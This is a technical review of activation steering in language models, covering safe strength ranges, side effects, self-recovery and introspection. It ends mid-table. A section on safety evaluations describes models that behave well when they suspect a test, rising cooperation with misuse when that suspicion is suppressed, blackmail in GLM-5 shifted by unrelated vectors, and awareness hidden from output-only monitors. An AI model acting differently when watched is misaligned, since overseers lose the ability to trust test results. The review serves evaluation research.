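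Even the best compromise is poor here. On a scale from 0 to 2, the steered model averages 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean is 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the unsteered model when simply told to mention the tower. Coefficients above 20, about four times the feature's natural maximum, nearly always produce gibberish. Claude 3 Sonnet still wrote coherent text with its Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times the maximum, so the multiple at which text breaks down also differs between models.

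If a hidden state starts at right angles to the steering vector, a push of 0.4 to 0.5 times the state's length raises its cosine with that vector from 0 to about 0.37 to 0.45. Perplexity rose steeply around these angles in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, so at the strengths people find most useful, a small increase in strength can raise perplexity sharply.

### How the best coefficient varies by behaviour

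In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, steering at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviours included formatting habits, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

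In Bas and Novak's experiments, coherence and relevance fell steadily as the steering coefficient rose. The trait score peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, because the judge couldn't recognise a trait, such as a pirate persona, in incoherent text. The toy model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts no such fall, because it counts words that belong to the concept instead of assessing whether the trait is recognisable.

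The peak trait score, and the coefficient at which it occurred, depended on the kind of behaviour. Stock characters and formatting habits reached the highest trait scores, at modest coefficients, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier. A minority of behaviours, mostly involving format or style, benefited from stronger steering. Steering toward public figures worked worst, and quality declined early.

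Bas and Novak also compared average trait scores under steering with those from a prompt that described the persona to the same model.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

This ranking conflicts with the one from the coefficient sweep, where stock characters peaked above personality traits, and the paper does not explain the difference. Public figures come last in both. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change the model's manner but can't supply facts about a person's life. Llama evidently has enough information about Marie Curie to play her when prompted, so public figures seem to rank last because the vector doesn't bring those facts into the answer.

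Coherence averaged 49 under steering and about 88 under prompting, while relevance averaged 44 and around 80. These averages cover all trials, so they may overstate how much a well-chosen coefficient lowers coherence and relevance.

The best coefficient also depends on how many examples the vector was built from. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors built from more examples kept improving at higher ones. One reason is that averaging over more examples reduces the effect of random differences between texts, which push the hidden state without adding any of the behaviour. Going from 10 examples to 100 shrinks this effect by a factor of about 3. But Bas and Novak also report that the average difference between the two sets of activations got smaller as the dataset grew. Unless they rescaled the vectors, the same coefficient therefore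 steered less strongly with more data, which would partly explain why vectors built from more examples worked at higher coefficients.

### Losses on exam questions

Claude 3 Sonnet's general knowledge held up fairly well between −5 and 5 in Anthropic's test, but a commercial tool's default setting can be well outside any such range. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) evaluated Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a plain-language request into a set of sparse-autoencoder features and values. They tried 14 requests, such as being funny, concise or misleading, on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models had to reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini graded the behaviour and the coherence of the reasoning from 1 to 5.

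| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, request in the prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, request in the prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
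| Llama 3.3 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

On the smaller model, Auto Steer improved the behaviour score by about a third of a point over prompting but lost 20 percentage points of accuracy. The effect varied widely between requests. Answers to exam questions are already professional and analytical, so steering toward those styles had little to add and usually did less harm. The smaller model's accuracy was 60.8% when steered to be concise, 32.2% when steered to be funny, with a coherence of 1.4, and 24.7% when steered to be educational, which is no better than guessing among four options. Making the same requests in a prompt did not cause such losses, so they come from the steering rather than from the difficulty of answering in the requested style.

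Sprejer and colleagues argue that steering disrupts the model's reasoning as well as the surface of its text, because less coherent answers were more often wrong, with a correlation of about 0.3. This is limited evidence, because they counted a response with no properly marked answer as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy may be a failure to finish the task in the required format. They also tested only the vendor's default strength. A lower setting might have kept most of the behaviour with much less damage, and the larger model may have lost less simply because its default was milder.

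Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found almost the opposite pattern. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, humorous and passionate ones. MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except one that makes up facts, even at strengths where the models' ordinary answers were incoherent.

The test format probably explains much of the contrast. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response tokens. If the response to an exam question is a single letter, steering affects almost no text, but in a chain of reasoning it affects hundreds of tokens, and errors can accumulate. A stable MMLU score is therefore poor evidence that a steered model can still write or reason at length.

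They also found that coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed one. Their explanation is that amplification moves the model towards text it would rarely write, while suppression moves it back towards neutral answers.

Where the vector is added also matters. The usual method adds it to the full hidden state, which also carries all the other information the model is using. Izawa and colleagues instead steered the three attention heads (small parts of one attention layer) that contribute most to the persona. They compared the average persona score each method could reach while coherence stayed above 80 out of 100. For humour in Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 17.8 with the usual method and 60.7 with the three heads. Steering the heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons, and most of the exceptions involved amplifying harmful personas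 in Llama.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) did find a loss on MMLU in the same two models. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on data that made them evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts. Subtracting the matching vector at inference time reduced the unwanted trait but lowered MMLU scores. They then tried adding the vector during fine-tuning instead. Because the vector already supplied the trait, the training built less of it into the weights, and accuracy fell little or not at all. Izawa and colleagues built their vectors with the same procedure, so steering with such vectors doesn't always cause the loss. It may come from the fine-tuned models, the steering strengths or the way each team ran the exam.

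### Does the usable range narrow in larger models?

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models tolerate steering better. Braun and colleagues found that larger models stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones, and suggest that the additional layers absorb the disturbance. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) searched for the largest coefficient that kept the text coherent and generally found lower limits in smaller models. Steering can also have a larger effect in larger models. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), its average effect on the probability of a target word rose about 3.4-fold between Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, although it levelled off after 2.8 billion.

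*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, describes a small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models that suggests the opposite. Claude ran the experiment, which tested whether steering could make a model give a false answer when asked what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the difference between the model's activations at the words "owl" and "hawk" in otherwise identical sentences about the caracara. At each strength, the test recorded how often the answer contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model could still solve.

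The smaller models had a range of steering strengths at which they called the bird an owl and could still write code. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the false answer, so they had no such range. The three smallest models showed the same trend on a question about geography and another about planets.

The author argues that the range of usable steering strengths may be narrowing. Below that range, a capable model recovers from the steering, and above it, the model loses its abilities. If the lower limit rises faster than the upper one as models improve, eventually no usable strength will remain. This would matter for safety researchers who steer models to stop them suspecting a test, since that also means making a model believe something false.

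The author acknowledges that the post's evidence is weak. They think a specific false fact is an unusually hard target, perhaps because larger models store facts redundantly across many layers, and say they may not be very good at steering. The difference between model sizes worries them more than the absolute difficulty.

Several people who replied thought the method was too crude to support the conclusion. One suggested that adding a single vector may push a larger model's more complex activations into states that never occur naturally, and that better vectors could keep working as models grow. Another recommended steering more layers and asking more varied questions. This person reported no clear limit on Gemma 3 models up to 12 billion parameters when using a different, weight-based method. A third wondered whether Google had deliberately made its open models resistant to steering. The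 author thought this was unlikely because Gemma exists partly for this kind of research.

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Studies of style and sentiment mostly find that larger models can be steered more strongly before their text breaks down. The Gemma experiment suggests that the strength needed to override a well-known fact also rises with model size, possibly faster. The usable range depends on the ratio between these two strengths, and few studies measure both across model sizes. So far, there is good reason to expect trouble only when steering a large model against something it knows well.

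### Models that recover in mid-answer

The idea that capable models can recover from steering comes partly from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues' *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked five models to explain everyday and mathematical topics while steering them with a sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. For each feature, they chose a strength at which the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

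Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer and improved it in 3.8% of trials, while the four smaller models did so in under 1%. In one case, the model was asked how to calculate probabilities while being steered with a feature for human body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a reasonable explanation of probability. A judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. Steering was still active during the second attempt, which contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

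Recovery depends strongly on steering strength. McKenzie and colleagues tested ten strengths on either side of the one that gave a score of 30, and the model recovered most often slightly below that strength. Weaker steering gave it little to correct, and stronger steering made it repeat itself without being able to stop. When the model did start again, its new attempt was most likely to improve on the first at a somewhat lower strength, where 83% did.

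Much of this recovery seems to come from the model reading its own text. When given the beginning of an off-topic answer, an unsteered copy started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always succeeded. The steered model started again in 2% to 3% of matched cases and succeeded in about half of those attempts. Steering causes these errors and also makes the model worse at correcting them.

McKenzie and colleagues examined how a steered model stays on topic after correcting itself, even though the steering continues. They compared what it wrote after a natural correction with what it wrote after an equally long on-topic passage from an unsteered copy. The text scored 54.5 after a natural correction, 30.4 after the unsteered passage, and 8.7 with no passage. They conclude that having on-topic text to build on explains only about half of the improvement. Part of the remaining gap could be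 a selection effect, since the natural texts came from episodes in which the model had recovered, while the comparison texts were not selected for recovery.

A simple instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. All these figures exclude cases where a model returns to the subject without explicitly starting again, so the true recovery rate may be higher in both small and large models.

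### Models that notice the push

Other researchers ask the model whether it notices the steering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread or justice, to Gemma 3 27B at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The researchers told the model that they might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The model was most likely to both notice the injection and name the concept at a strength of 4. At a strength of 2, it reported an injection in 10.8% of trials, and it never reported one when there was none.

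Detection also varied greatly between concepts and depended on training. The base version of Gemma, which had no training as an assistant, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Removing the internal direction behind the assistant's refusals raised detection at a strength of 2 from 10.8% to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials. The altered model became incoherent at higher strengths.

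When a steered model reports an injected thought, the strong injection may just have made it more likely to answer yes to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this on small models by asking them, while steered, questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Injection raised the score of "yes" on these questions as much as on the question about injected thoughts. Stronger injection increased this bias but did not improve real detection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about its own models, in which strong injections at early layers had seemed easy to detect.

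Gemma's lack of false alarms does not answer this objection, because the researchers measured false alarms without any injection, when there would be no bias towards yes. Pairs of concepts that the model detects well provide a better argument. In 23.3% of these pairs, the model reported an injection both when the researchers added the difference between the two vectors and when they subtracted it. If detection depended only on how far a vector pointed towards "yes", the model should have reported at most one of the two. But a general tendency to say yes after any large disturbance could still produce this result.

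Detection, like recovery, can fail when steering is too weak or too strong. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) injected 821 concepts into a Qwen and a Llama model at a range of layers and strengths. Qwen showed signs of detection at lower strengths than Llama, and both models became less coherent as the injection grew stronger. An injection strong enough for a model to detect can therefore also be strong enough to prevent the model from reporting it.

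## Changes in behaviours that were not the target

A steered model can write fluently and keep its exam scores while its political answers, its biases or its readiness to refuse requests change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, call this entanglement: an intervention aimed at one behaviour also alters others. A short calculation shows how this can happen and why it tends to grow with strength. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 that represents a second behaviour, and let $\theta$ be its angle to the steering vector $v$. Steering changes the amount of the second behaviour in the hidden state from $u \cdot h$ to

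$$u \cdot (h + \alpha v) = u \cdot h + \alpha\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

If a steering vector has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction for a second behaviour, a push of length 10 moves the activations by 2 along that second direction, and doubling the coefficient doubles the shift. Accidental overlap is small, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. Related behaviours are likely to overlap more, because the texts used to make a steering vector usually differ in several ways at once, and people who write about one subject often write about related ones.

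The calculation covers only the steered layer. Later layers can still link two behaviours whose directions are at right angles. The change in behaviour also need not be proportional to the shift, since a tiny shift may be enough to make a model refuse a request it was already close to refusing. Off-target effects are hard to predict from the geometry alone, so researchers have to measure them.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

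Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet was an early attempt to measure off-target changes systematically. The researchers ran every test on each of the 29 features, so they also tested a feature for ageism on the questions about abortion. The sweet spot between −5 and 5 also held for accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The researchers were surprised that it was much the same for all 29 features. One possible reason is that the loss of ability depends more on the size of the steering vector than on its direction.

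Durmus's *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (2024) gives an example of how the answers changed. Researchers asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and" and steered it with a feature for awareness of gender bias. Without steering, the model offered six endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it gave one ending, with "she", and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it did not complete the sentence and instead talked about women in elementary-school teaching.

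The bias tests used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that measures stereotyping in nine categories. On this test, the gender-bias feature increased age bias (13%) more than gender bias (10%). (These are probably percentage points, since the study elsewhere describes a fall from 25% to near zero as a decrease of 25%.) The researchers had labelled the features by the texts in which they become active, so a feature labelled as awareness of gender bias may simply make the model pay more attention to gender, which could increase bias.

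Steering changed political opinions much more. Raising the steering factor from −5 to 5 on a feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs changed that share by only 3.9. The labels of these two features were therefore a poor guide to which one would have more effect on the model's answers about immigration.

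Some of this spillover probably reflects which opinions occur together in the training text, because prompts caused it too. Durmus gave the model five descriptions of a view on abortion, from strong support for abortion rights to strong opposition, and then asked it about immigration. The share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%, depending on the description. Prompts could also be too strong. One describing general opposition to abortion produced 83% anti-abortion answers, but one describing opposition in all circumstances produced only 68%.

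Off-target effects can also be beneficial. Steering with a neutrality feature or a multiple-perspectives feature tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without reducing accuracy on BBQ. Steering with the neutrality feature reduced accuracy slightly.

The large political shifts are convincing, but the smaller changes are less certain. The researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples per question, which they acknowledge made the results noisy. They also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, so some effects may come from a distorted reading.

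### Measuring many behaviours at once

Siu and colleagues extended this kind of test to five steering methods and three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to hallucinate less, to show less bias or, as a test of safety, to comply with more harmful requests. They then measured the effects on 17 datasets covering seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. Their measure of entanglement is the root-mean-square change in the scores outside the target area:

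$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$, and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the target area. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also counts improvements as entanglement. Entanglement can also be modest when one score changes a lot. If one of ten scores falls by 30 points and the others stay the same, entanglement is only 9.5.

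Steering changed social behaviour and moral and political judgement most, whichever behaviour the researchers targeted. Social behaviour here includes flattering the user, favouring particular brands, claiming human-like traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Entanglement in the worst-affected area exceeded 10 points in Llama 3.1 8B and was around 5 points in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points on average.

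The direction of a side effect often differed between models. Steering against one kind of hallucination made Gemma 2 2B choose more left-leaning political statements and Llama 3.1 8B more right-leaning ones. The direction also depended on how the researchers built the vector. Two methods made Llama invent unsupported facts less often, but one also made it contradict its source documents less often and the other more often. Researchers therefore can't reliably predict a vector's side effects from tests of a different vector or on a different model.

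Siu and colleagues also divide each method's improvement on the target by its entanglement, to help developers choose between methods. A negative ratio must mean that the target behaviour got worse, because entanglement can't be negative. Siu and colleagues instead describe negative ratios as cases where steering increases entanglement more than it improves the target. A high ratio doesn't guarantee a large improvement. One method scored 8.7 for reducing bias in Qwen 2.5 7B, although no bias steering in the study improved the target by as much as 20%.

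The study did not vary strength on its own, but it came close by comparing steering with and without a filter. By default, the filter discarded steering settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a KL divergence of 0.1. Without it, steering was at least as effective at reducing hallucination and raising compliance, but entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only the prompts that seemed to need it undid much of this increase, except when the target was bias, probably because questions about bias look so much like ordinary instructions that the steering switched on too often.

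### Strengthening refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, show the side effects of stronger steering more clearly. They looked for features that were active when the small model Phi-3 Mini refused a dangerous request, and found one that reliably increased refusals when held at a high value. They chose 10 as a balanced setting and 12 for uses where safety matters most. The refusal rates in the table come from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests.

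| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the steering strength from 10 to 12 made the model refuse another 5% of harmful requests and another 28% of harmless ones, and it halved the maths score. Even the balanced setting is hard to recommend for a general assistant, since it refuses two in five harmless requests. The safety instruction did far less damage on these measures but stopped fewer harmful requests. On a second set of harmless requests, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, the model refused 55% with the instruction and 46% with steering at the stronger setting.

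The steered model's lower exam scores are surprising, unlike its additional refusals of harmless requests. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its exam answers, but it answered worse in every subject area, including maths. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than the other options.

To test whether safety features caused the losses, the researchers strengthened a feature for Western philosophy in Phi-3 Mini instead. Accuracy fell at least as much in some tests, and the model generated the false claim that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses therefore seem to come from this way of steering rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. Llama 3.1 8B also lost accuracy when steered towards refusal, with its MMLU score falling from 68% to 59%.

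These losses are much larger than the changes in reasoning that Siu and colleagues measured. The KL filter probably explains part of the difference, because it removes settings that disturb ordinary answers. O'Brien and colleagues also used a fairly small autoencoder (24,576 features) and suggest a larger one might separate refusal from other functions more cleanly.

### Three tests of specificity

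An intervention is specific if it changes only the behaviour it is meant to change. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides this requirement into three tests and applies them to steering against over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

General specificity is whether a steered model keeps its fluency and its scores on unrelated tasks. Control specificity is whether it keeps the behaviour most closely related to the target. When steering is meant to reduce over-refusal, for example, the model must still refuse harmful requests. Robust specificity is whether that related behaviour also holds in unusual or adversarial conditions. Goyal and Daumé list 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Most included some test of general specificity, only two covered control specificity even in part, and none tested robustness.

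One study tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers chose each steering coefficient to maximise the gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones, so the choice of strength already took safety into account. Using a difference of averages as the steering vector raised Llama 3.2 3B's compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 68% to practically 100%. Its MMLU score rose by a point, but its safety score on harmful requests fell from 95% to 87%. In Gemma 2 2B, the same method raised compliance by 18 points with no loss of safety on ordinary harmful requests. Even when safety on ordinary harmful requests holds up, steering against over-refusal can weaken a model's resistance to adversarial prompts.

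Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern when they steered models to follow a supplied document that contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models improved at this and could still answer from memory when there was no document. But they also became easier to mislead with irrelevant documents, presumably because the steering had made them rely more on any document, useful or not.

One of the five methods tries to remove entanglement directly. It finds a direction $v$ for over-refusal and a direction $u$, of length 1, for justified refusal, and subtracts the overlap:

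$$v' = v - (u \cdot v)\,u$$

If $v = (3, 4)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, subtracting the component of $v$ along $u$ leaves $(0, 4)$, which no longer moves the state along $u$. The method gave moderate gains and reduced robustness less than most of the others, but it did not prevent the loss entirely. Subtraction can only protect behaviours that someone has thought of and found a direction for.

### Steering a model that suspects a test

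Off-target effects are a particular problem when safety evaluators use steering to test a model. The UK AI Security Institute describes evaluation awareness as models recognising that they are being evaluated and changing their behaviour as a result. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would pass, and might misbehave afterwards. Evaluators therefore try to suppress the suspicion with a steering vector and compare the model's behaviour with and without it. This comparison is informative only if the vector doesn't also directly affect misbehaviour.

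In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a model they had trained to add type hints to its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Type hints are notes on the kind of data a variable holds, and their presence showed whether the model was acting as if it were being evaluated. With a steering vector, the researchers could make the model write code during an evaluation as it would in ordinary use.

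Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar test of a commercial model. The researchers built steering vectors from pairs of prompts in which only one prompt indicated an evaluation. One vector averaged several contrasts by Hua and colleagues, and a second used the same contrasts in a chat format. A third contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one simply having a conversation, and a fourth contrasted fiction with reality. The researchers also built control vectors from sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

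They subtracted the vectors at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 equals the average length of the hidden state in the middle layer. A strength of 0.1 was roughly the highest at which strange or broken output remained negligible. The total push can be considerably larger than 0.1, because each layer's push stays in the hidden state and the next layer adds another.

The vector contrasting testing with conversation had the clearest effect. In automated audits, where another model probes Claude in many simulated situations, suppressing this vector made Claude mention being tested less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The increase was largest for cooperation with users' misuse and with harmful operator instructions. The control vectors had much smaller effects, but so did the other three evaluation-awareness vectors. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotage of research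 and framing someone for a crime, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero with every vector. Scores on two sets of biology questions didn't change significantly either, so the researchers found no sign that Claude had been hiding knowledge.

On the blackmail test, the researchers used a tool that translates activations into words to look for unexpressed awareness in Claude that it was being tested. Steering reduced this awareness substantially, but it remained fairly common, which makes the near-zero results less reassuring. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also examines awareness that models act on without mentioning it, which a monitor that reads only the output would miss.

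The increase in the audits is ambiguous for a different reason. Anthropic suggests that wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how Claude recognises attempts at misuse. If so, suppressing that thought would disable a safeguard that also works in ordinary use, making the steered model look worse than the unsteered one.

### The bookshelf vector

UK AISI's Model Transparency Team repeated the procedure on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using the blackmail scenario. Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post, reports that vectors from unrelated contrasts changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors did. One of these unrelated vectors came from contrasting two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf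 typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and to frequent remarks that the situation was a test.

The team also tested the model's maths and use of software tools to make sure steering had not badly damaged its abilities. The effect of a steering vector could reverse as its strength increased, so a result at one strength might not hold at another.

Nobody has shown why the bookshelf vector has this effect. One possible reason is that a vector from a single pair of sentences contains every difference between them, including accidental ones that averaging over many pairs would reduce. GLM-5 may also have been close to switching between blackmailing someone and declaring the situation a test, in which case steering in many different directions could change which it did. This would fit the much weaker effects in Claude Opus 4.6, whose blackmail rate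 stayed near zero with every vector.

The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour due to evaluation awareness, but it advises caution about safety claims based on steering. Smith goes further and recommends that laboratories rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline, because they are not neutral. This recommendation seems mistaken. The effects of unrelated vectors show how much behaviour can change for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, and evaluators need to know this.

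### Controls for a steered safety test

The evaluator needs the full spread of effects from many unrelated control vectors, applied with both signs and with the same lengths, layers and range of strengths as the target vector. A single control or an average over several is not enough. If one control raises blackmail by 30 points and another lowers it by 30, their average effect is zero, although either alone could have produced a striking result.

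Suppose an evaluator compares one target vector with 19 controls. If the target vector were no different in kind from the controls, it would have the largest effect of the 20 by luck 5% of the time. With four such target vectors and the same 19 controls, the chance that one of the four has the largest effect is 4 in 23, or about 17%. An evaluator who tries several vectors and reports the strongest result therefore needs more controls than one who chose a single vector in advance.

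Control vectors should be built from contrasting sentences as well as from random numbers. In Raj's experiments, random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the answers, so a target vector could easily have a larger effect without being specific to the target behaviour. Sentence-based vectors are a stricter comparison because they point in directions that the model uses to process text.

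Another control is to test one side of the contrast separately. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a blog post about the model Qwen3.6-27B, used 270 pairs of prompts that contrasted an automated grader with a human evaluator. Steering along this difference changed how often the model misbehaved in simulated scenarios, but the effect could come from moving towards the automated grader or away from the human one. A follow-up in the comments tested a separate human-grader direction. Steering towards it reduced misbehaviour, as steering towards the human side of the original vector had done. The comment also suggests that the vectors it compared share a component for the mere presence of a grader, since they point in similar directions.

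Evaluators also need to check that steering reduced the model's awareness of being tested and changed nothing else. That awareness should fall in the model's activations as well as in its words. Evaluators should also test the steered model on harmful requests that the unsteered model does not suspect are tests. If steering makes it comply with those too, the vector is probably acting on compliance directly.

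A model could also notice the steering itself and take it as a sign that it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report when someone had added a steering vector. The best one detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training and named the concept in 71.2% of cases, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts. Models without such training are much worse at this.

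Another option is to make the test more convincing, which avoids steering and its off-target effects. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness depends on how plausible the task is, and that removing instructions to reflect on the situation from the system prompt eliminated it even in capable models. If an unsteered model in a more plausible test misbehaves in the same way as the steered one, the misbehaviour is much less likely to be an off-target effect of the vector.

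## Measuring over-steering, and the measures that mislead

An experiment can detect over-steering only if its measures change when steering does damage. Macocco and colleagues tested the measures alongside the steering methods. They used SmolLM3-3B and three sizes of Qwen3, each in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, further trained to answer requests. For each of 60 concepts, they compared prompting and fine-tuning with three ways of steering: contrastive activation addition, a vector taken from a trained classifier, and a learned linear map that makes ordinary activations resemble those for text about the concept. Each combination produced 1,000 continuations of generic prompts such as "Tell a story". A larger language model graded each continuation from 0 to 2 for the concept, fluency and following the instruction.

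In the base models, steering that reliably introduced the concept also made the text much less fluent and pulled it away from the prompt, partly because the text repeated itself. The instruction-tuned models stayed fluent but hardly mentioned the concept, and most of their text was indistinguishable from unsteered output. Prompting and fine-tuning produced more fluent text, with more of the concept in it, than any of the steering methods. But all three steering methods were better than prompting and fine-tuning at removing toxicity.

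The result for instruction-tuned models may reflect steering strength more than training. The paper reports one average for each model and method, not results across a range of strengths, so these models may only have needed stronger steering. Yang and colleagues steered instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, and their most effective method raised the concept score by 1.3 points out of 2. The toxicity result is missing some data on side effects, because the judge's safety restrictions often stopped it from grading how well the detoxified text followed the prompt.

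### Why perplexity misses broken text

Many steering papers use perplexity to check fluency. Macocco and colleagues calculated perplexity with a separate language model and compared it with the judge's fluency grades. They used 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method, with "no method" counted as a method. The rank correlation was 0. The type-token ratio, which is just the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with the grades.

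Loops are the main reason perplexity can mislead. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence about carrots with an average loss of 3 nats per token, which is a perplexity of 20. It then repeats the sentence nine times. The repeated tokens are easy to predict, so their average loss might be 0.05 nats. The average over the whole text falls to 0.35 nats and the perplexity to 1.4, which looks like an improvement in fluency.

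The table shows five short texts from the paper, with each text's perplexity and its embedding similarity to the word "carrot". The type-token ratios come from counting the words.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio | Similarity to "carrot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.3 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Two plain sentences on carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| A fact about London's population | 14.4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
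| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit | 17.5 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The loop has the best perplexity, and an odd but grammatical question has the worst. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) also criticizes perplexity for scoring loops well and original writing badly. Perplexity can still be related to damage when the correlation is zero, because over-steered text can be a loop, with very low perplexity, or a jumble of unrelated words, with very high perplexity. A rank correlation can't detect a relationship in which damage occurs at both extremes.

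The type-token ratio has the opposite weakness, because a jumble in which no word repeats scores a perfect 1. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it should only be compared between texts of similar length. The 0.81 is partly a result of the judge's instructions, which listed repetition as a sign of poor fluency. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would detect damage subtler than loops. It is still worth reporting alongside perplexity, because each detects a failure that the other misses.

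Perplexity is more trustworthy when the steered model predicts existing text, such as Wikipedia passages, as in the experiments by Raj and by Aparin and Gaintseva. The model can't lower its score by repeating itself, because it doesn't write the text. But this measures how much steering damages its predictions on ordinary prose, not the quality of what it writes.

### Gains on multiple-choice questions

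*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that steering in real use has to hold across a whole response. A gain on multiple-choice questions may therefore not carry over. Raj chose his settings on multiple-choice questions, then had the models write free answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A judge scored these answers from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
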